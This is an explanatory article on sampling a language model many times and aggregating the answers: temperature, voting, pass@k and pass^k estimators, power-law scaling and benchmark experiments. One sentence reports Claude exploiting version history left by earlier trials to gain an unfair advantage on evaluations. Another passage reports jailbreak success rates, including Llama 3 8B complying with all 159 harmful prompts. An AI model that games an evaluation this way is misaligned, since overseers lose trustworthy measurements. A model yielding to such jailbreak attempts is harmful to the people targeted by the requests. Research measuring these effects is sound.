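# Sampling a Language Model Many Times and Combining the Answers: What It Shows About Reliability and Latent Capability

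## Drawing many answers and combining them

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, usually picking each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In repeated sampling, a user sends the model one question many times in separate runs, keeps every answer, and applies a rule that turns them into a single result. Each complete answer is called a draw, and all the draws for one question form a pool. For an agent (a model that also calls tools and changes files or databases), a draw is a whole run, from the first instruction to the final state.

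Developers sample repeatedly to get better results from an existing model. Evaluators do it to study whether the model can ever solve a problem, which answer it usually gives, and how much its answers vary from one run to the next. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### How a model picks each token

The unit of output is the token: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

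pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user can usually change. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) credits this use of temperature to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities at a low and a high temperature:

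| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Both rows have the same scores and the same ranking, but the gaps between the probabilities differ. At a temperature of 0.5 the model picks token C about once in 63 times, and at 2 almost once in five. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. Software that accepts a temperature of exactly zero takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, the probabilities approach equality and the text becomes noise. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, point out that the softmax leaves every token some probability, including tokens that would break the sentence, so a higher temperature also raises the share of unusable text.

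After each pick, the program appends the token to the text and computes a new set of scores. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one early pick can change everything after it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, one of which is to deny the customer's request. With the scores in that example, the chance of a denial is 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and 7.9% at temperature 2.

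Many systems also trim the list of possible tokens before picking one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) remark in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability will solve every problem if the number of draws is unlimited. Asking whether a model can ever solve a problem is therefore informative only when the number of draws is specified. Trimming removes the guarantee of eventual success, because it sets the probability of some answers to exactly zero.

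### What makes draws independent

Draws are independent when each run starts from the same prompt in a fresh context and has no access to the output of any other run. The model then has a fixed probability p of answering the question correctly on each draw, called its success rate, regardless of the results of earlier draws. Ten answers requested in a single conversation are not independent, because each answer becomes part of the model's input for the next.

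The draws are independent only in the sense that the random picks in one do not affect the picks in another. They all come from the same model and the same prompt, so a misconception in the model turns up in most of them, and drawing more answers does not remove it.

Repeated runs need more care with agents, because one run can affect later ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history that earlier trials had left in the code repository. A shared environment can also lower results. If several runs fail because the machine is short of memory, those failures are not independent. The remedy is to start each run in a clean environment. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, starts each of three trials from a fresh, isolated copy of the database. Even then, the agent may not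 be the only source of randomness. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents with a simulated customer that was also a language model. The customer's wording changed from trial to trial, so the success rate depends on both the agent and the simulated customer.

Repeated draws at temperature zero often differ. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the difference in September 2025 to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group varies with the load, which changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. The company wrote replacement routines that produced identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of one model but reduced throughput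 by about 61.5%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect of such rounding differences on token probabilities and found it negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect is large enough to change benchmark results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero. Because these differences reflect conditions on the server, they are a poor substitute for sampling from the model's own probabilities, which requires a temperature above zero.

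### Rules for combining a pool

An aggregation operator is any rule that turns a pool into one result. The most generous rule counts a question as solved if at least one draw is correct. It needs a verifier, a check that marks each draw right or wrong. The verifier can be a set of unit tests for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics. In both cases, a user can run the check and keep the draw that passes. On a benchmark of word problems, the verifier is the answer key, and users don't have one for problems outside the benchmark. Brown and colleagues therefore separate coverage, the share of problems for which some draw is correct, from precision, the ability to find that draw in the pool.

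The plurality vote needs no verifier. A script extracts the final answer from each draw, counts identical answers and returns the most common one. Papers usually call this majority voting, although the winning answer may come from far less than half of the draws. The vote works only where answers can match, and two essays will hardly ever be identical. A script that treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers splits the vote between them.

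In a weighted vote, some draws count for more than others. The weight may be the probability that the model assigned to the draw, but this probability shrinks with every additional token and so favours short answers. The usual correction is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. The weights must be summed for each answer, because averaging them would ignore how many draws gave that answer, and one confident draw could then outrank thirty that agree on a different answer.

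Best-score selection keeps the draw that a reward model (a second model trained to grade answers) scores highest. This can select a correct answer that appears in only one draw, but it can also select a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, also tried scoring each draw by the average log-probability of its tokens, which takes less compute because it needs no second model.

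Numerical estimates can be combined by taking their median, which works even if no two draws agree exactly and is barely affected by a few extreme values. For plans, reviews and other free text, another model call can synthesize a new answer from all the draws. This answer may combine correct parts from different draws, but it may also introduce a mistake that none of them contained, so it needs its own check.

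### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k and pass^k describe a pool of answers without choosing one from it. For a question with success rate p, the probability that at least one of k draws is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this probability over all questions in a test. Pass^k is the same average for the probability that all k draws are correct, which is p^k. The two measures are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

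Nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate both measures from a pool of n draws, of which c are correct, where n is at least k. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, the estimates for one question are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k draws from the pool that contain only failures. Each group fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share also averages (1 − p)^k over many pools. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any pool size. The same reasoning applies to pass^k, with successes in place of failures.

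Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate c/n into the simple formula, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives values that are too low on average, and still somewhat low even when n is more than five times k. This method is equivalent to drawing answers from the pool and putting each one back, so the same failure can count twice. For pass^k, the same method gives values that are too high on average, because the same success can count twice.

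Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported values of k up to 100. Agent runs cost far more, so evaluators of agents use far fewer. *E-Bench*, for example, reports the average success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 from just three runs per task. The estimates are still unbiased, but for a single task the estimates of pass@3 and pass^3 can only be 0 or 1.

Pass@k and pass^k are averages over questions, so the overall success rate does not determine them. For example, a model might take two tests of two questions each. On the first, it always solves one question and never solves the other. On the second, it solves each question half the time. Its success rate is 50% on both tests, but pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50% on the first, and 87.5% and 12.5% on the second. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. That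 figure is correct for a single task or a set of equally hard tasks, but pass^3 would be higher on a set of mixed difficulty with the same overall success rate.

A pass rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model passes none of a hundred trials, the task is usually broken.

### One pool and three verdicts

In an invented example, the correct answer to an arithmetic problem is 36, and ten draws give the answers 24, 36, 24, 30, 24, 36, 24, 48, 36 and 24. Three of the ten are correct, so n = 10 and c = 3.

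| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0 |

The model looks strong on pass@5, since someone with a verifier and five draws would expect a correct answer about 92% of the time. The plurality vote returns 24, a wrong answer that received five votes to the correct answer's three. The model is close to useless on pass^3 for anyone who needs it to be right every time, since fewer than one in a hundred groups of three answers is entirely correct. The substitution shortcut would have given 0.832 for pass@5 and 0.027 for pass^3.

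Other operators can also give different answers. The median is 27, halfway between the two middle values, which none of the draws gave. The result of a weighted vote depends on the weights. If each draw that ends in 36 has a weight of 0.9 and each that ends in 24 has a weight of 0.5, the correct answer, 36, wins by 2.7 to 2.5.

In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) generalize pass@k and pass^k by measuring how often at least a given fraction of k draws is correct. The measure equals pass@k when the fraction is just above zero and pass^k when it is one. With a fraction of one half, a third of all groups of four draws from the pool above meet the threshold, since they contain at least two correct draws. The measure counts only correct draws, so its result can differ from that of a plurality vote. Four correct draws out of ten fall short of one half,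 but they win the vote if the six wrong answers all differ.

### Where the method came from

The measure pass@k comes from research on program writing. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 to evaluate systems that turn pseudocode into code. In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced the unbiased estimator and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Many different programs can do the same job, so comparing a draw with one reference solution reveals little about whether it works, while unit tests check this directly for the cases they cover. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for tasks where an agent needs to succeed every time, such as customer service, where it handles the same kind of request repeatedly and each failure affects a customer.

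*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) made voting over sampled answers a standard technique. The method first prompts the model with worked examples, which lead it to write out its reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). It then samples multiple solutions, 40 in the main experiments, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. Finally, it discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The method requires no extra training or second model, and it raised accuracy on most of the benchmarks tested.

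The method depends on Wang and colleagues' explicit hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. This is plausible because a problem usually has one right answer and many ways to go wrong, so unrelated errors tend to produce different answers. The invented pool shows how the method can fail. Five draws ended in 24, as they might if the problem's wording made one particular misreading likely, and the vote returned that wrong answer.

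## What probability theory says about a pool of answers

### One question, then a whole benchmark

Independent chances of failure multiply, so k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula for one question:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each draw is independently correct with probability p, each extra draw multiplies the chance that every answer is wrong by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer takes nine draws when p = 0.3 and 299 when p = 0.01.

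The formula does not work on a benchmark's average success rate. Suppose the model's success rate is 0.6 on every question in one half of the benchmark and 0 on every question in the other half. The average is 0.3, and the formula then gives a pass@10 of 0.97. The true value is 0.50, because ten draws include a correct answer for nearly every question in the first half and for none in the second.

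Using the mean success rate in the formula overestimates pass@k whenever success rates differ between questions and k is at least 2. The failure probability (1 − p)^k curves upward as a function of p, so its average over the questions is higher than its value at the average p (Jensen's inequality). Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the same inequality in *When More Sampling Hurts* and note that a wider spread of difficulty around the same mean can only enlarge the gap. For pass^k, using the mean gives an underestimate. In the example, the true value for ten draws is 0.003, while the mean gives 0.000006, because a few easy questions supply almost all the perfect runs.

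### From exponential gains to a power law

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per question and found that the benchmark average improved far more slowly than an exponential. It followed a power law, with the share of unsolved questions falling in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of answers per question and α is a constant. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how this could happen when each question should improve exponentially. They plotted separate curves for 128 competition mathematics problems, using the Pythia family of models, and found that each curve fell exponentially even though the average followed a power law.

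This happens because of the very hard questions. The table shows the share of questions still unsolved after k draws on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a mean success rate of 0.5.

| k | Every question has p = 0.5 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | p concentrated near 0 and near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.176 |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.0010 | 0.018 |

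On the evenly spread benchmark, the unsolved share after k draws is exactly 1/(k + 1). After 100 draws, nearly all the questions with a success rate well above 1/100 have been solved, and most of those left have rates below 1/100. Questions with rates that low make up about a hundredth of the benchmark. After 1,000 draws, the boundary and the share of questions below it are both about 1/1,000. The average therefore depends on how many questions lie close to p = 0.

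Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Let the density of success rates near zero be c·p^(α − 1), where a smaller α means more very hard questions. The unsolved share after k draws is the integral of (1 − p)^k times this density. For large k only small values of p matter, and there (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Substituting z = pk moves every k outside the integral:

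unsolved share ≈ c · k^(−α) · ∫ e^(−z) z^(α − 1) dz = c · Γ(α) · k^(−α)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(α), which is a constant. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent α, the density near zero must have this shape.

The usual way to model such a spread is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to p^(α − 1)(1 − p)^(β − 1). When p comes from this distribution, the number of correct draws on a random question follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. Given that a question has already failed j times, the chance that the next draw succeeds is

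α / (α + β + j)

The right-hand column of the table has α = β = ½, and the evenly spread benchmark has α = β = 1. On that benchmark, a question that has failed 99 times has a 1 in 101 chance of success on the next draw. This chance is low because the long run of failures is evidence that the question is hard, not because the question's success rate has changed. Multiplying the chances of failing the next draw after j = 0 to k − 1 failures gives the whole curve, which for large k approaches a constant times k^(−α), where β affects only the constant.

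Halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of draws by 2^(1/α), so a smaller exponent means more draws. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi fitted curves of this kind to results on competition mathematics and obtained exponents that include 0.34 and 0.38, so each halving takes roughly six to eight times as many draws. Levi's formula also has a factor for the highest coverage the model can reach, since questions with p = 0 stay unsolved at any k.

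When α is below 1, the mean number of draws needed to solve a random question is infinite. The mean equals the sum of the shares of questions still unsolved after 0, 1, 2 and more draws. On the evenly spread benchmark, the borderline case, this sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit even though half of all first draws succeed. Meir and colleagues conclude that, with many questions and a limited number of draws, working on each question until it is solved uses most of the draws on a few hard ones. They prove that moving to the next question after every failure, and returning only when all the others have been tried, solves more questions with the same number of draws, whatever the spread of difficulty.

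The power law depends on both the model and the benchmark, and it does not always hold. Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed attempts to jailbreak models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests they normally refuse. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, complied with all 159 prompts within the permitted number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard prompts, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law. Any finite benchmark must eventually behave the same way, because once k is large enough, the hardest solvable question accounts for nearly all the remaining improvement and the curve becomes exponential again. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that so many benchmarks show a power law in the range measured so far because designers deliberately include a range of difficulties and because researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern than about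 its absence.

### Condorcet's jury and the plurality vote

Pass@k requires a verifier to find the correct draw. The classical theory of what a group can achieve without one began with the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem in 1785. The theorem assumes a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and voters who err independently and are each right with the same probability above one half. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) states the theorem in two parts. First, a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more reliable as the group grows. Second, its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

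If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, a vote of eleven 75% and a vote of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the law of large numbers brings the share of correct votes closer to 60%, and random variation becomes less likely to push it below half. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

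Questions put to a language model usually have many possible answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. Pivato lists several extensions of the jury theorem to plurality voting, including one by List and Goodin in 2001. A success rate above one half still guarantees the right result in the limit of many samples, because no wrong answer can be as common. Below one half, the result depends on how the errors are distributed among the wrong answers.

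Two invented questions, both with p = 0.3, show the difference. On the scattered question, each of fourteen wrong answers has probability 0.05. On the misleading question, one wrong answer has probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.2 is spread over wrong answers that never repeat. The table gives the probability that a plurality vote returns the correct answer, counting ties as failures.

| Draws | pass@k, either question | Vote correct, scattered question | Vote correct, misleading question |
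|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | about 0.01 |

Pass@k is the same for both questions because it depends only on p. As more answers are sampled, the vote becomes more accurate on one question and less accurate on the other. A rule requiring a strict majority would fail on both, because the correct answer's share settles near 30%.

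The gap between the two rules is large in practice. Bay and Yearick analysed a public dataset in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. More than half of its answers were correct on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%.

By the same law of large numbers, the share of draws that give each answer approaches that answer's probability as the pool grows, so the plurality vote converges on the most probable answer. The vote's accuracy on a question tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. If answers tie exactly for most probable, the result is left to chance. Over a benchmark, the vote's accuracy converges to the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct, while pass@k converges to the share of questions with any chance of success. The next section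 gives measurements of the gap between these two limits.

Voting can even be less accurate than a single draw. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and the other half are like the misleading question, one draw is right 60% of the time on average. The vote's accuracy converges to 50%, because voting raises accuracy by ten percentage points on each easy question and lowers it by thirty on each misleading one.

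How many draws the vote needs depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers, a and b. Over n draws, the expected lead is n(a − b), and the random variation in the lead is roughly the square root of n(a + b). The expected lead is twice the variation when n is about 4(a + b)/(a − b)². This is 80 draws for the misleading question, and 6,000 for a question whose top two answers have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29. Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler rule, that the vote settles after a number of draws comparable to 1/Σpₐ², where the sum runs over the squared probabilities of all the answers. This quantity measures how many answers have a substantial probability. It is only about five or six for the nearly tied question, so a user following the rule would stop while the top two answers are still almost equally likely to win.

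A weighted vote has a similar limit. Each answer's total weight grows in proportion to its probability times the average weight of the draws that give it, and the answer with the largest product wins. Weights can therefore raise the limit only if they are higher on average for correct answers, while random or uninformative weights leave it unchanged.

### Independent draws, shared errors

On the misleading question, the draws are independent, and each has a 50% chance of giving the same wrong answer. Condorcet's guarantee fails there because the success rate is too low and the errors agree, not because the draws are dependent, the explanation people sometimes give for a failed vote.

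Draws can be independent on each question and still look correlated across a benchmark. Take the earlier example in which half the questions have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0, and suppose an evaluator picks one at random without knowing which kind it is. The first draw is correct with probability 0.3. If it is correct, the question must belong to the solvable half, and the chance that a second draw is correct rises to 0.6. If it is wrong, that chance drops to 0.17. The chance changes because the first result gives the evaluator information about the question, not because the first draw affects the second.

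Statisticians call such draws exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Pivato recounts that Ladha proved a version of the jury theorem for exchangeable votes in 1993. By a theorem of de Finetti, a sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no votes that could continue indefinitely behaves like a set of independent votes that share one unknown success rate. That rate can represent a common source of information, such as the evidence all jurors in a trial have seen. Dietrich and List showed in 2004 that if all voters rely on a small set of unreliable sources, even an enormous electorate is no more reliable than those sources. Repeated draws from one model are an extreme case because they all rely on a single source.

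Pivato proves that suitable voting rules still converge on the truth when voters are correlated, provided that the average covariance between voters approaches zero as the group grows and some milder conditions hold. For draws on a randomly chosen question, the covariance between any two results is the variance of p across questions, which is 0.09 in the example above. It stays at 0.09 however many draws are pooled, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence. A different prompt or model might help, because it can change the probabilities of the answers themselves.

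In Bay and Yearick's data, the 256 draws per problem were repeated in five separate sessions, which let them check whether a problem's success rate changed between sessions. It varied hardly more than chance alone would produce, as expected if each problem has a fixed p and the draws are independent. The most common answer was still wrong on 55% of the problems.

The same is true of numerical estimates. Pivato mentions Galton's 1907 principle, now known as the wisdom of crowds, that the average of many independent estimates converges on the true value. This assumes that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model tends to overestimate a distance by 20%, the average of its draws converges on a figure 20% too high. The median of a large pool converges on the median of the model's own distribution, whether or not that is the true value.

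When an evaluator estimates a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, the correlation across questions makes extra draws on the same question less informative than draws on new questions. The intraclass correlation, covered in the later section on variance, measures this loss of information.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the number of draws

The unbiased estimator of pass@k needs at least k draws per question, but many uses call for a k larger than the number of draws available. For instance, a developer who has tested each prompt only a few dozen times may want to know how often a rare harmful answer will appear across millions of users. The obvious approach is to extrapolate the measured curve to larger k.

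*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that the data often cannot determine how the curve continues. Two invented benchmarks illustrate this. On the split benchmark, half the questions have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0, as before. On the solvable benchmark, 80% of the questions have p = 0.15 and 20% have p = 0.9. An evaluator draws two answers per question on each benchmark.

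| | Split benchmark | Solvable benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no correct draw out of two | 58% | 58% |
| Questions with one | 24% | 24% |
| Questions with two | 18% | 18% |
| True pass@10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| True pass@100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With two draws per question, the two benchmarks give identical results, and a million more questions of the same kind would not distinguish them. A third draw per question would reveal the difference, because pass@3 is 0.47 on the split benchmark and 0.51 on the solvable one.

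The general rule uses the moments of the difficulty distribution, which are the averages over questions of p, p², p³ and so on. The jth moment, mⱼ, equals pass^j, and with n draws per question an evaluator can estimate pass^1 up to pass^n. Pass@k is a combination of the first k moments. For example, pass@2 is 2m₁ − m₂ and pass@3 is 3m₁ − 3m₂ + m₃. If k is greater than n, the evaluator lacks at least one of the moments needed. Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n there are two difficulty distributions that produce exactly the same counts from n draws but different values of pass@k. They also construct such a pair for n = 64 in which one distribution leads to a power law and the other eventually to an exponential, so the counts alone cannot establish that a power law holds.

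The missing moments can matter a lot or hardly at all. Singh and Singh treated Brown and colleagues' 10,000 draws per question as the truth, worked out what an evaluator would see with only 16 or 64 draws, and calculated the full range of values compatible with those results. The table shows the share of questions still unsolved after 1,000 draws.

| Benchmark and model | Reference value | Range from 16 draws | Range from 64 draws |
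|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, GSM8K of school word problems, and CodeContests of programming contest problems. The ranges from 64 draws are encouragingly narrow, but they assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly, which would require infinitely many questions. These benchmarks have between 127 and 140 questions each. Singh and Singh also give a bound that holds for a finite sample and uses only the share of questions with no correct draw. For MATH with the 8B model, 16 draws per question would typically yield a 95% interval from practically zero to 42%.

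No simple summary of difficulty predicts how wide the range will be. The most troublesome questions have success rates between about 1/k and 1/n, low enough to produce few successes in n draws but high enough to be solved within k. But the only GSM8K question in that band, with 13 successes in 10,000 draws, causes almost no uncertainty, because every other question has a success rate above 0.2 and so it stands out clearly in the counts. When Singh and Singh changed only the easy questions in a synthetic test, the relative width of the range from 16 draws varied by a factor of 28.

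The theorem applies to counts pooled over questions that the evaluator treats as a random sample. On a fixed list, each question has its own p, which the evaluator could in principle estimate separately, but these estimates help little when there are few draws. A question with no success in 64 draws could easily have a p of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, which would give a pass@1000 of almost 1, 0.63 or 0.10 respectively.

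Researchers who extrapolate have to supply the missing information as an assumption. The most common method is to plot the measured values on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) find several faults in this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the line all come from the same draws, so their errors are correlated, although the regression assumes they are independent. Some points are also more precise than others. The power law that the line represents may appear only at values of k larger than any in the data. In their tests, the extended line often predicted pass rates above 100%.

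Their alternative fits a Beta distribution to the success rates, choosing the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Each new draw goes to the question with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the question with the fewest attempts. Easy questions soon accumulate successes, so most draws go to the hard questions, which determine pass@k at large k. Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, treating the results of 10,000 draws per question as the truth. Their method's forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets. On the real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of the uneven allocation from that of the better fit, though uneven allocation helped substantially in some simulations.

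These results are good evidence that the Beta assumption works on benchmarks like the ones tested, but they don't establish that it will work on a new one. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with an unlimited budget their forecast need not converge on the true pass@k, because the real difficulties may not follow a Beta distribution. Singh and Singh found a case of this. They fitted the same Beta model to 64 draws per question, without the uneven budget, and compared its forecasts with estimates from the full data. On MATH it overestimated the share of questions still unsolved after 1,000 draws by 33% for the smaller language model and 43% for the larger, and on CodeContests by 6%. On GSM8K it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, when the estimate was 0.21%. A smooth curve fitted to 126 fairly easy questions assigns almost no probability to one isolated hard question. The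 error is trivial for pass@1000 itself, since both figures round to 100%, but the forecast share of unsolved questions is too low by a factor of about 200.

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates, the range compatible with the data, and model-based forecasts separately. Measuring pass@k directly can take far fewer than k draws per question. If an evaluator draws answers to each question only until the first success, or until k draws have failed, the share of questions solved is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. On a benchmark with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, measuring pass@1000 this way takes about 7.5 draws per question on average. The average rises with the number of very hard questions, because every unsolved question uses all 1,000 draws.

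## Experiments with answers that can be checked

On a benchmark with a verifier, researchers can measure how often a pool of sampled answers contains a correct one and how often a given rule selects a correct answer. The earliest experiment below tested the plurality vote.

### Voting on word problems

Wang and colleagues tested their voting method on models with 20 billion to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared a vote over 40 sampled answers with a single greedy answer to the same prompt. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The smallest model, UL2-20B, improved from 4.1% to 7.3%, and the strongest GPT-3 model in the test improved from 60.1% to 78.0%.

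Voting did not help UL2-20B on a task where it did no better than chance. The task describes a coin that people either flip or leave alone, and asks whether it is still heads up. The model was right 50.4% of the time with a greedy answer and 50.5% of the time with the vote.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability that PaLM-540B assigned to it. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, on a second set of word problems called SVAMP, and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

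| Rule | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 56.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Plurality vote | 74.4 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Sum of length-corrected probabilities | 74.1 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Average of raw probabilities | 56.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Average of length-corrected probabilities | 22.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

The length-corrected weights made almost no difference because they were nearly the same for every draw. PaLM-540B assigned about the same probability to its wrong solutions as to its right ones, so its probabilities were of little use for weighting the votes. With raw probabilities, one short draw can outweigh dozens of longer ones, making the result little better than a single answer. The averages do worst because an average over one or two draws varies more than an average over thirty. The highest average therefore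 often belongs to a rare answer, and rare answers are usually wrong.

### Up to 10,000 draws per problem

Forty draws are enough for a vote but too few to study problems that a model solves once in a thousand tries. Brown and colleagues took up to 10,000 draws per problem on four benchmarks and up to 250 on a fifth, SWE-bench Lite, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real software projects. On SWE-bench Lite, each draw is a complete agent run, and the project's unit tests are the verifier.

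| Benchmark and model | One draw | Many draws |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 draws) |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 draws) |
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 draws) |

With enough attempts, DeepSeek's weaker model overtook the best system at the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt per problem. It was also cheaper than stronger models at 2024 prices. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the benchmark for $10.80. With the same agent software, one attempt per problem solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer gets this benefit only with tests that can verify a fix. Otherwise, someone has to read all five attempts.

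Brown and colleagues compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 at equal amounts of computation and found that the better choice depended on the task. The smaller model, which could be sampled more times, had the higher pass@k on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, while the larger one nearly always did better on CodeContests.

The Pythia result is the most surprising in the table, since a model with only 160 million parameters reached a correct answer on more than half of a set of competition math problems. However, no Pythia model, including one 75 times as large, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 draws. Brown and colleagues suspect that the family saw too little code in training. It is also easier to be right by luck on MATH, where the answer is often a short number, than on CodeContests, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

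Faults in the verifier also matter more when the pool of samples is large. On 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code, so each extra sample was another chance for incorrect code to pass by luck. Removing those problems changed the results little. In CodeContests, by contrast, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions rejected at least one solution listed as correct, which may make a model look weaker than it is.

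The GSM8K answer key also contained an error. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave the keyed answer at least once in 10,000 draws for every problem except the one with the wrong key. The smaller 8B model produced the mistaken answer in some draws, so the problem counted as solved under pass@k.

### Finding an answer and choosing it

Brown and colleagues also tested three rules for selecting an answer without an answer key: taking a plurality vote, choosing the draw with the highest reward-model score, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 draws to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the rule that improved most went from 40.50% to only 41.41%.

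The same gap appears in the pools of 256 draws that Bay and Yearick analysed. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the draws at a temperature of 0.8 on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Measure on MATH-500 | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| One draw correct | about 0.27 |
| Plurality vote correct | 0.45 |
| At least one of 256 draws correct | 0.88 |

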